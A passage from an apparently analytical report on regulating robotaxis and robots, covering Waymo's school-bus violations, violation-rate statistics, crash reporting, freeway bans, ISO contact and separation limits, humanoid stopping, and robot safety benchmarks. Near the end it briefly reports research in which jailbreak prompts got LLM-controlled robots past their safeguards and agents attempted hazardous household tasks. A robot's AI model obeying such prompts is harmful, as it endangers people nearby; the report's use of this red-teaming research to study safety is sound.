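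Waymo's cars therefore accounted for perhaps 0.2% of the driving and a larger share of the violations. They may meet more buses per mile than other cars because they spend more of their time on city streets, so this estimate neither refutes nor supports the claim that they are better at obeying the rule. They may still be better at avoiding collisions.

### What the counts after the fix can show

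NHTSA's finding that most incidents followed the fix is also a count without a denominator, so it doesn't show that the fix failed. Suppose there were 40 violations in the ten school weeks before the fix and 60 in the 36 school weeks after it, when the fleet was driving twice as far each week. Most violations would have come after the fix, but the cars would have met about seven times as many buses as before, so the violation rate per bus encountered would have fallen by nearly 80%.

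Waymo's statement about citations has the same weakness. The months since March include the summer holidays, when few school buses run. A citation also requires a camera or a police officer, and probably few places are as well equipped as Austin. Eight months without a citation is still encouraging, since Austin's cameras had previously caught a Waymo car several times a month.

The public cannot yet reconcile the two statements. Only about seven Austin violations after 17 November 2025 have public dates, compared with 19 up to 20 November. Unless the published lists are badly out of date, NHTSA must have counted many incidents that the district has not published. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing, notes that NHTSA marked the total as confidential.

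### Compliance as a rate

No fleet can prove that it will always obey a rule such as "always stop for a loading school bus". A regulator can only estimate the violation rate, which is the share of encounters with loading buses in which the vehicle breaks the rule. The rule of three applies here as it does to deaths. If a fleet meets 30,000 loading buses and stops correctly for all of them, we can be 95% confident that its violation rate is below 3 in 30,000, or 1 in 10,000.

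Peña said in January 2026 that Waymo's cars safely navigate thousands of school bus encounters a week. If that means 3,000 encounters a week with loading buses, the fleet could reach 30,000 in ten school weeks. A similar statement about deaths would require 275 million miles of driving, which would take the fleet about 16 months. The test can continue after a few violations, but it takes longer.

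| Violations recorded | Encounters needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 | School weeks at 3,000 encounters a week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 10 |
| 1 | 47,000 | 16 |
| 2 | 63,000 | 21 |
| 5 | 105,000 | 35 |

A good fleet would usually pass at the first attempt. If it broke the rule on average once in 100,000 encounters, it would have a 74% chance of completing 30,000 without a violation.

Waymo's cars clearly did not meet this standard straight after the fix. At least six violations occurred in Austin alone between 17 November and 14 January. At 3,000 encounters a week, the whole national fleet would have met about 25,000 buses in those eight weeks, or fewer because of the Christmas holidays. That gives a violation rate of at least 1 in 4,200. Even at 9,000 encounters a week, the rate would be about 1 in 12,500, without counting violations in other cities.

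A bad update would show up even faster. If a release raised the rate to 1 in 500, the full fleet would commit about six violations a week. A company that first gave the release to a tenth of its cars would expose fewer children but learn more slowly. Those cars would average 0.6 violations a week, so the company would have to wait five weeks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

The calculation assumes that encounters are independent, but many are not. A car that passes the same bus stop every morning provides much less information than one that meets buses on many streets, in rain and in low sun. The regulator should therefore ask for results by city, lighting and type of road, and start a new count after any update that affects how cars respond to buses.

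It also has to decide what rate is acceptable. At 3,000 encounters a week, a limit of 1 in 10,000 allows about 11 violations in a 36-week school year. If the fleet grew tenfold, the same limit would allow about 110. A school district might reasonably want the permitted rate to fall as the fleet grows.

### Who has the data

Calculating a violation rate requires a record of every encounter, including those where the car stopped correctly, and the company has most of this information. On 3 December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus. For each incident, the agency also requested the software version, the exact location, any exchange with remote staff, an explanation of the software's decisions, and video from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation to 30 seconds after it. Those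 answers would be enough to calculate a violation rate for each software release, but outsiders cannot do so while the total number of incidents is confidential.

The violation rate depends on what counts as an encounter. Waymo's "thousands of school bus encounters" may include buses that were moving or parked, which would make the rate look lower than it is. A fair definition would count only encounters in which the bus had its stop arm out and the car had room to stop. NHTSA's request defined the behaviour broadly, to include passing a bus whose arm was just beginning to extend.

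More seriously, a company's own log may omit the cases that a regulator most needs to find. If the software fails to recognise a school bus, the log may contain neither the encounter nor the violation. Cameras on the buses do not depend on Waymo's software. In Austin, a contractor's program flags possible violations, its staff review the video, and the school police decide whether to send a citation to the vehicle's registered owner. This system keeps evidence of violations, but the contractor and police have no reason to count the cars that stopped.

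Combining the two sources would fix most of this. Each bus could record when and where its stop arm was out, and the company could supply the positions of its cars at those times. An auditor could then list every encounter, whether or not the car had recognised the bus, and check a random sample against the video. The school district and the company would both have to share their vehicles' movements, so an independent body should probably hold the data.

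### Crash reports leave out violations

The main source of federal data on automated vehicles covers only crashes. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) describes the current reporting rules and seeks to extend them for three years. A company must report a crash within five days if somebody dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, the vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or an automated vehicle's crash leads to a tow. It must report less serious crashes of automated vehicles monthly if they cause property damage and meet further conditions, such as damage above $1,000.

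NHTSA has also reduced its reporting requirements. Several companies no longer all have to report the same crash unless they have different information, and a company no longer has to file a monthly report if it had no crashes. This saves paperwork, but without those monthly reports it is harder to tell whether a company had no crashes or failed to report them. The agency still expects about 5,400 reports a year on automated driving systems.

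Mandatory reports quickly alert regulators to the events they cover. Waymo reported the Santa Monica collision on the day it happened, and NHTSA opened an investigation five days later (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). The Atlanta incident hurt nobody, so Waymo did not have to report it, and NHTSA opened its investigation 25 days later because somebody had filmed the car. Waymo had found another violation on the same date through its own monitoring, and its engineers had developed a fix by 30 October. If Waymo had been required to report such violations, NHTSA would have learned of the problem without a passer-by's video.

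The investigation also shows that a specific rule can reveal a fault that a harm rate misses. When NHTSA opened the investigation, the file listed one incident, no crashes and no injuries. Waymo already had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so a regulator that looked only at harm would have had no reason to act. Because of the stop-arm rule, officials could identify a particular fault, and Waymo could correct at least one cause of it before a child was hurt.

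The UN rules adopted in June 2026 require manufacturers to monitor their systems in service and report safety-relevant events to the authorities. If these reports include only what a company considers important, an authority will have the same difficulty as NHTSA. The authority could instead ask each manufacturer to report how often its vehicles encounter certain situations, such as school buses loading children, red lights and closed lanes, and how often they commit violations in them. The list of situations should be short because each one needs a clear definition and some independent check.

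### Recalls of software that is already gone

When a maker recalls private cars, it has to find the owners and persuade them to visit a garage. Waymo owns all its robotaxis and had replaced the faulty software 23 days before it filed the school bus recall. The recall still put Waymo's explanation on the public record and gave NHTSA a specific remedy to check. Waymo's safety board decided on the recall after looking at how often human drivers pass school buses, so even the company did not treat a comparison with people as decisive.

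Austin reported a new violation two weeks after Waymo completed the update, but NHTSA did not open its query until almost a year later. The fleet would have met 30,000 buses long before then, so a shortage of data explains little of the delay. A recall for a driving behaviour could set a deadline for this evidence. The company would state the violation rate from before the fix, then report the rate over the first 30,000 encounters after it. EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo favours further discussion of how recalls should work for software that changes over time.

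Waymo can act much faster when it restricts its own cars voluntarily. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty car that detected deep flood water on a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026 and drove on at reduced speed. That same day, Waymo stopped its cars from driving at times and in places where they were likely to meet similar floods. It acted after one incident, but had kept driving during school bus hours in Austin after 19 incidents. A car that loses control in a flood is in more immediate danger than one that creeps past a bus, and floods are rare enough that the restriction disrupts little service. Still, the school district could fairly ask why Waymo had responded less cautiously to its evidence.

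In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide when to suspend service if it has proof that its computer driver is breaking road rules. He notes that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars, which would have cost money but let the service continue during school hours while engineers collected evidence that the fix worked.

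The NTSB has no enforcement authority, although transport companies typically adopt its recommendations (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*).

### Tickets and permits

Traffic fines have little effect on a company of Waymo's size. Austin's fines were $300 each, so 24 of them would come to $7,200. When NHTSA requested data, it threatened penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each failure to respond properly, with a maximum of about $139 million. Waymo could therefore pay far more for withholding information about the violations than for committing them.

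An Austin school police officer, Pickford, argued that the small number of Waymo violations still mattered because about 98% of people who received a citation in the first term did not receive a second. Most drivers would not receive a second citation in a few months anyway, so this figure is weak evidence that people learn from a fine and Waymo's software does not. If 7,000 citations were spread at random across 700,000 drivers, only about 1% of those cited would get another. Annual violations fell after the cameras arrived, which is better evidence of deterrence if the district counted violations the same way before and after.

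California police used to have no way of citing a car without a driver. A citation for a moving violation went on an individual's driving licence, so officers who saw a Waymo car make an illegal U-turn in San Bruno could not issue one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026). Since 1 July 2026 officers have been able to send the manufacturer a "notice of AV noncompliance". The manufacturer must then give the state's Department of Motor Vehicles details within 72 hours, or 24 in more serious cases, according to Speedway Media's *Who Gets a Ticket When a Driverless Car Is Pulled Over?* (2026).

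Koopman told the same outlet that a fine of a few hundred dollars means little to a large company, but that a documented record helps the DMV act on patterns. Jacobs reports in *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis* that the department can restrict, suspend or revoke an operating permit if the manufacturer can't correct a problem. It can also limit where a fleet drives and how fast.

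The DMV used such a restriction in November 2026. Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered freeway construction zones that spring, including seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the cars failing to recognise the zones and prioritising the avoidance of other hazards too highly. Waymo suspended freeway driving, updated the software in June and resumed. On 5 November three of its cars drove into a construction zone on US Route 101, and the next day another tried to get past police vehicles holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway.

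California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November, according to Kelety's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Although Waymo noted that the construction zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, the department called the cars' repeated entries into these zones an "imminent hazard" because people and equipment were working there. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its corrections work, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026).

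The DMV acted within a week, using only evidence of how the cars behaved, and left Waymo free to drive on ordinary streets. This seems a proportionate response to a repeated fault in one setting. The public still can't tell how often Waymo's cars handled construction zones correctly, so the case for the ban depends on how dangerous each incursion was and on the failure of the earlier fix.

### Penalty points for one driver in thousands of cars

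Many places give human drivers penalty points for offences and take away the licence of anyone who collects too many. Nobody has yet worked out a good equivalent for a fleet. Counting points for each car would not work, because 24 violations could be spread across 24 cars running the same software, leaving each car with a nearly clean record. Applying one person's points limit to a whole fleet would be far too strict, and a limit that rose with the amount the fleet drove would amount to a limit on the violation rate.

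Points also show whether a driver improves after being caught. The closest equivalent for a fleet is whether the same violation recurs after the company has announced a fix. Such recurrence prompted both NHTSA's query and California's freeway ban. In California, officials use their judgement to decide how to respond. This suits violations that vary widely in seriousness, but neither the company nor the public knows in advance how many violations will lead to a restriction.

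For each important rule, a regulator could announce how many violations would trigger a penalty. For school buses, it might restrict a fleet that commits eight or more violations in the first 30,000 encounters after a fix. A fleet with a true rate of one violation per 10,000 encounters would average three, and would reach eight by chance only about 1% of the time. A fleet with a rate of one per 2,000 would average 15, and would reach eight about 98% of the time. The regulator could then require safety drivers during school bus hours until the company had recorded enough encounters without a violation.

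## Do the same answers hold for robots that are not vehicles?

Standards for factory robots already consist mostly of behavioural and failure requirements. They set how far a robot must stay from a person, how hard it may press on each part of the body and how reliably its emergency stop must work. They don't set a maximum number of injuries per hour. A regulator could hardly check such a limit today, because no public record combines the injuries robots cause with the hours they work near people.

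### What the injury data show

Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 deaths in 26 years of government records. The robot struck the worker in 78% of them, and 83% involved stationary robots. Most factory robots of that period worked behind fences, so the death rate per hour spent near a person could have been high even though the total was small.

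*Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (Gihleb et al., 2022) compared US regions with different levels of exposure to robots. Regions with one standard deviation more exposure had about 1.2 fewer workplace injuries a year per 100 workers. This result resembles a positive risk balance because it includes the effect of robots taking over dangerous jobs from people, but it can't show whether any particular robot is safe to stand beside.

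The evidence on newer robots is mainly single incidents. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a Unitree H1 humanoid that lost control and damaged equipment during testing in July 2025. It also cites a lawsuit in which a former safety engineer at Figure AI alleged that the company's humanoids could hit with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull.

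Data may soon be scarce more because operators don't report it than because robots have spent too few hours near people. Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) reports that China made more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026. If each worked 2,000 hours a year near people, together they would accumulate 80 million hours a year. By the rule of three, 30 million hours without a death would show a death rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour, the EU's indicative figure for automated vehicles. The robots would accumulate those hours in less than five months. Many probably spend far less time near people, but nobody will know unless operators have to report both hours and injuries.

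### Keeping a person and a robot arm apart

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Part 1 is for manufacturers, and Part 2 is for integrators, the companies that install robots in a workplace. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2025 edition with the previous one, from 2011. The 2011 edition named four ways for people and robots to share a space but gave few details. A separate specification, ISO/TS 15066, added those details in 2016, and the 2025 edition includes most of it.

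The new edition also drops the term "collaborative robot", because an arm that is harmless carrying a foam block may be dangerous carrying a blade. An integrator has to assess the whole application, including the tool, the workpiece and the program.

One of the four methods is speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot slows down or stops as a person approaches. Zhang, Faris and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace*, give the formula for the minimum distance:

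S = v_h (T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- v_h and v_r are the speeds of the person and the robot towards each other
- T_r is the time the system takes to react, and T_s the time the robot then takes to stop
- S_s is the distance the robot covers while stopping
- C allows for how far a body part can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it
- Z_d and Z_r are margins for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot

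Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards a robot moving at 1 m/s. The system reacts in 0.2 seconds, the robot brakes at 2 m/s², and the last three terms add up to 0.33 m. The second column below repeats the calculation for a slower robot.

| | Robot at 1 m/s | Robot at 0.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's movement until the robot has stopped | 1.12 m | 0.52 m |
| Robot's movement before it brakes | 0.20 m | 0.05 m |
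| Robot's movement while it brakes | 0.25 m | 0.02 m |
| Reach and measurement margins | 0.33 m | 0.33 m |
| Minimum distance | 1.90 m | 0.92 m |

Most of the distance comes from the person's movement, so the result depends heavily on the assumed walking speed. At 0.8 m/s, the faster robot would need only 1.34 m. Zhang and colleagues used 0.8 m/s for people placing blocks at a small table, and with a slow robot they arrived at about 0.35 m. As with the safe following distance for cars, the formula gives a cautious distance only if its inputs are cautious. The 2025 edition makes the formula itself binding.

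*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a typical installation, in which a laser scanner watches an inner protective zone and an outer warning zone. The robot runs at full speed while both zones are clear, slows in proportion to how far somebody has crossed the outer zone, and stops when they enter the inner one.

This is a situational requirement, and an inspector can test it by walking towards the robot. It's also easier to meet than most duties on the road, because the scanner doesn't have to recognise a person. The robot can stop for anything that enters the zone and lose only a little production, whereas a car that stopped for every plastic bag would cause crashes.

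### How hard a robot may touch someone

Where contact is likely, integrators can use power and force limiting, which caps the force and pressure of a collision. In *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) trace the limits to tests at the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when it began to hurt. For impacts shorter than half a second, the standard allows twice the force, except on the face, skull and forehead.

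To turn a force limit into a speed limit, engineers treat the robot and the body part as two masses that meet at a spring, which represents the person's tissue. At the moment of greatest compression, the spring has absorbed

½ × [m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H)] × v²

where v is the robot's speed at impact and m_R and m_H are the two effective masses, meaning the mass that actually takes part in the collision. A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F holds F²/2k of energy. Setting the two equal gives the highest permitted speed:

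v = (F / √k) × √(1/m_R + 1/m_H)

We can work this out for a Franka Emika Panda, a light robot arm whose effective mass is about 5.5 kg when calculated by the standard's method. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) provides the body data.

| | Chest | Skull and forehead |
|---|---|---|
| Force limit for slow contact | 140 N | 130 N |
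| Force limit for a short impact | 280 N | 130 N |
| Stiffness | 25 N/mm | 150 N/mm |
| Effective mass of the body part | 40 kg | 4.4 kg |
| Highest speed at impact | 0.80 m/s | 0.21 m/s |

The force limits for slow contact are almost the same for the chest and the forehead, but a robot arm may hit the chest nearly four times as fast. The forehead is six times stiffer, so the force rises much more quickly, and the forehead limit has no allowance for short impacts.

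The formula assumes the body part can move away. A hand trapped against a table can't, so it has to absorb all of the robot's energy. Zanella and colleagues calculated average speed limits for the same arm across its workspace. With an accurate estimate of the arm's effective mass, the limit for hitting a free hand was 2.2 m/s. If the hand might be trapped and the integrator used the standard's simpler estimate of the mass, the limit fell to about 0.3 m/s. They also found that the standard's method may underestimate the risk to a trapped body part.

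If the robot can't tell which part of the body it might hit, it has to assume it could hit the face. Its speed limit is then about 0.1 m/s, less than a tenth of walking pace. Better perception can therefore let a robot move more than ten times faster within the same safety limits, which gives companies a strong commercial reason to rely on perception. A regulator should also require the robot to return to the lower speed limit when its perception fails.

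Zanella and colleagues show that the permitted speed is proportional to the contact area. The tabulated forces assume an area of about 1 cm², so if the arm held a screwdriver with a tip of 0.1 cm², its speed limit at the chest would drop from 0.80 to 0.08 m/s.

These are behavioural requirements in physical units. Their clear advantage over a harm rate is that an integrator can measure the force with an instrument before anybody works beside the robot, and the 2025 edition makes such measurements compulsory. The threshold is also cautious, because pain begins well before injury. But the table of limits is in an annex that is formally only informative, although the binding text refers to it. The limits are based on healthy adults, with no separate data for children or frail old people, who are much more likely to meet a robot at home than in a factory.

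### Robots in homes and public places

ISO 10218 excludes consumer products and service robots that interact with the public. Personal care robots come under ISO 13482, which dates from 2014 and is now under revision. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at a South Korean research institute, criticises the proposed revision for setting no limits and containing no test methods or means of enforcement. The revision does cover hazard identification, risk assessment and different uses.

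The complaint about enforcement seems misdirected, since an ISO standard is voluntary until a government or customer requires it. The lack of test methods is more serious, because two manufacturers could each assess the risk of a robot that helps people out of bed, reach different conclusions about how hard it may grip an arm, and both claim to have followed the standard.

Limits are harder to write for homes than for factories, though. A care robot has to touch people to do its job, so it can't be required to keep its distance. Zanella and colleagues also note that the existing limits concern collisions, and that nobody has a good method for judging long or repeated contact, such as lifting or guiding someone.

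China has proposed a mandatory ethics standard for humanoids. Global Times reports that a robot would have to identify itself as a robot whenever it is switched on and get explicit confirmation before intimate physical contact. Users could also turn off its emotional mode with one touch. An inspector could check these behaviours in minutes. They address deception and dependence, but would not protect a bystander from a robot that falls over.

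### Why a humanoid can't simply switch off

A machine is usually required to cut its power when it fails. A robot arm then brakes and stays where it is, but a walking humanoid collapses. Ding, Cui and colleagues call this the fail-passive gap in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026). Stopping a car can also be dangerous, as it was with the robotaxi in Wuhan, but a stationary car stays upright without its computer.

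Ding and colleagues, who work at Siemens, compared a humanoid with a conventional emergency stop. The conventional system has sensors that detect the danger, a safety computer that triggers the stop, and two heavy switches that cut the power. Engineers can calculate from component data that the whole chain will fail dangerously about once in 136 million hours. This rate measures how often the protection fails rather than how often people get hurt, so engineers can estimate it without waiting for accidents.

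In the humanoid, a wireless message and the robot's balancing software replace the two switches. The software runs on an ordinary computer, and nobody has established how often it fails. Ding and colleagues could therefore use existing methods to assess the sensors and the safety computer, but not the stop itself.

They built a work cell of 3 m by 1.5 m for a Unitree G1, with a light curtain (a row of beams that detects anyone who enters) across the open side. Detecting a person and sending the stop command normally took about a tenth of a second or less. The robot then needed between 0.3 and 1 second to come to a balanced stop, so the worst case was about 1.1 seconds. At the standard walking speed of 1.6 m/s, a person covers 1.76 m in that time, which is more than the depth of the cell. The curtain would have to stand at least that far from the robot, and farther if the robot might be walking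 towards it.

A walking robot's stopping time depends on where it is in its stride. With both feet on the ground it can stop quickly, but in mid-step it usually has to put its foot down first. Stopping too hard can knock the robot over, so a rule requiring it to stop as fast as possible would be bad.

The researchers also interrupted communication in four ways, three times each, and the robot came to a stable stand within 1.3 seconds every time. Twelve successes are encouraging, but the chance of a fall could still be as high as about 22% per stop.

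A failure requirement for a humanoid therefore has to cover two cases. If the balancing software still works, the robot must reach a stable stand within a set time from any point in its stride. If the software has failed, the robot will probably fall, and something else has to protect people. Ding and colleagues suggest limiting walking speed and adding physical protection. Other researchers have worked on making falls less damaging and on software that estimates the probability that a safe stop is still possible.

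Contact limits can't cover a fall. By a rough calculation, a 60 kg robot whose centre of mass is 0.9 m high releases about 530 joules when it topples. The limits for a short impact on the chest would allow a 60 kg object to hit someone with about 4 joules. Only part of the robot's energy would go into the person it landed on, but the difference is so large that the practical answer for now is to keep people out of reach of a fall.

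No published standard covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced. According to the proposal for a new one, posted by the British standards body BSI, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of moving around, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and ISO 13482 doesn't apply to industry. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover all such robots, however many legs or wheels they have. In mid-2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation. According to the German standards body DIN, the same text is also planned as a European standard.

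The head of standards at the US trade association A3 expected the ISO safety standard for humanoid robots to be published around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026). More than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on it.

Even then, Part 1 will apply only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It will not cover robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator. A remotely controlled humanoid sold for factory work could therefore fall outside the standard's scope, even though such a robot could fall over just as an autonomous one could. Part 2 will cover installing the robots in a workplace.

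### When the danger is in the meaning of an act

Suppose a household robot slowly carries a kitchen knife across the room and gently hands it to a four-year-old. The danger comes from what the object is and who receives it, even though the robot has hit nobody, exceeded no force limit and had no fault.

This problem has become more pressing as developers let general AI models, trained on text and images, decide what a robot should do. Such a robot can attempt almost any household task someone describes, so engineers cannot review every task in advance. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that starts a fire by heating a metal bowl in a microwave.

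The best-known tests of this kind are Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) introduced the first in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. They used real scenes and hospital injury reports to generate undesirable situations, then asked models to judge possible actions. They also gave the models written rules of behaviour, called constitutions. With the best rules, the models' judgements matched people's 84.3% of the time.

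*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* introduced a second version later in 2025. The new version adds generated videos in which a safe situation becomes unsafe, to test whether a model recognises that it should intervene. It also tests whether models respect the limits of a particular robot, such as the weight it can lift.

Both versions mainly measure judgement. The score of 84.3% doesn't mean that a robot would act wrongly in 16% of its tasks, because the researchers chose difficult situations. A high score also doesn't show that a robot would act well. Suppose a robot recognises a small child 95% of the time, and its model makes the right decision 98% of the time when it knows a child is there. The robot would still get about 7% of these encounters wrong, mostly because it failed to recognise the child, which a written question doesn't test.

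Tests in simulated homes come closer to measuring how a robot would act. *SafeAgentBench* (2025) gave AI agents 750 tasks in a simulated home, many of them hazardous. The most cautious agent refused only 10% of the hazardous tasks when the instructions were detailed. *IS-Bench* (2025) has 161 scenarios containing 388 risks, and checks whether an agent takes precautions at the right moment, before or after the risky step. Checking the timing is an improvement because a test that looked only at the final state of the room would pass an agent that turned off the stove an hour after leaving the kitchen.

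Tests on physical robots have mostly concerned deliberate misuse. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), Robey and colleagues wrote prompts that got around the safeguards of a commercial robot dog and a wheeled robot, often with a 100% success rate. All of these results come from models that developers have since replaced, so the scores are a poor guide to today's robots, though the methods are still useful.

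A regulator could turn the knife example into a situational requirement and measure the violation rate per encounter, as with school buses. An examiner would ask a real robot to hand various sharp objects to child-sized dummies, varying the room and the wording of the request. About 300 varied trials without a violation would put the rate below 1%. The examiner would also need trials in which an adult cook asks for the knife, because a robot that refused every request would otherwise pass.

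The difficulty is that a home needs many such requirements. Traffic law gives vehicle regulators a fairly complete list to start from, but there is no equivalent code for kitchens, and hospital injury reports cover only the ways people have already hurt themselves.

### Could a robot's failure probability be bounded instead?

He and colleagues, in a proposal led from Tsinghua University in Beijing, would replace long lists of situations with a statistical guarantee. They regard it as hopeless to prove that a complex robot is safe in every situation. They would instead prove that its probability of failure is below a threshold θ:

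Σ P(s) f(s) < θ

P(s) is how often situation s occurs, and f(s) is 1 if the robot fails in s and 0 otherwise. This is a limit on a failure rate, but developers would have to prove they meet it before large-scale use.

The proof has two parts. For situations simple enough to analyse mathematically, engineers prove that the robot never fails. The limits on distance and speed in ISO 10218 are natural candidates, although He and colleagues don't discuss them. For everything else, engineers test a sample of situations and add three allowances for error to the failure rate they find:

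- the sample may be unrepresentative by chance
- the model of how often each situation occurs may be wrong
- the robot may behave differently in the test than in reality

The total must stay below θ. Listing these errors separately is the most useful part of the proposal, because developers often report only the first. He and colleagues offer a research plan but no experiments, so the method is worth trying on a household robot. Suppose θ is one serious failure in a million tasks.

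Random error is the easiest kind to control. Ten million simulated tasks without a failure would put the simulated failure rate below about 0.3 per million, and importance sampling could reduce the number of tests needed.

Modelling the home is much harder. Suppose the model leaves out a situation that occurs once in 100,000 tasks, such as a toddler reaching up for whatever the robot is holding, and the robot fails in a fifth of these cases. That adds two failures per million tasks, twice the whole allowance. Developers of automated vehicles can estimate how often rare events happen from huge numbers of traffic recordings, but nobody has comparable recordings of private homes, and many families would object to being recorded.

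The difference between simulation and reality is equally awkward. The direct way to show that simulation misses fewer than 0.3 failures per million tasks is to complete ten million real tasks without a failure. At 20 tasks a day each, that would take about 1,400 robots a full year, which is already a sizeable deployment. Indirect evidence could reduce the number of real tasks needed, but someone would have to justify relying on it.

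He and colleagues, citing the Tianjin survey, suggest that automated vehicles would be ready if their crash rate were below 5 × 10⁻⁷ "per population". That figure is 1/350 of the world's road death rate, so it refers to deaths per person per year, not crashes. Regulators have no similar survey of the risk people would accept from a robot in their kitchen.

Estimating a failure rate also requires a definition of failure. He and colleagues mention collisions, falls and excessive contact forces, but a robot can gently hand a knife to a child without any of these. Their formula can include such an act only after someone has classified it as a failure. The statistical method therefore can't replace a list of unacceptable behaviours, because it depends on one.

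The proposal is more practical in a warehouse, because the tasks repeat, the operator can record nearly everything, and the public stays outside. A fleet of 1,000 robots that each completed 500 tasks a day would reach ten million tasks in 20 days. An operator could first keep people out of the robots' area, compare the recorded failures with the predicted ones, and let people in only if the prediction had been accurate.
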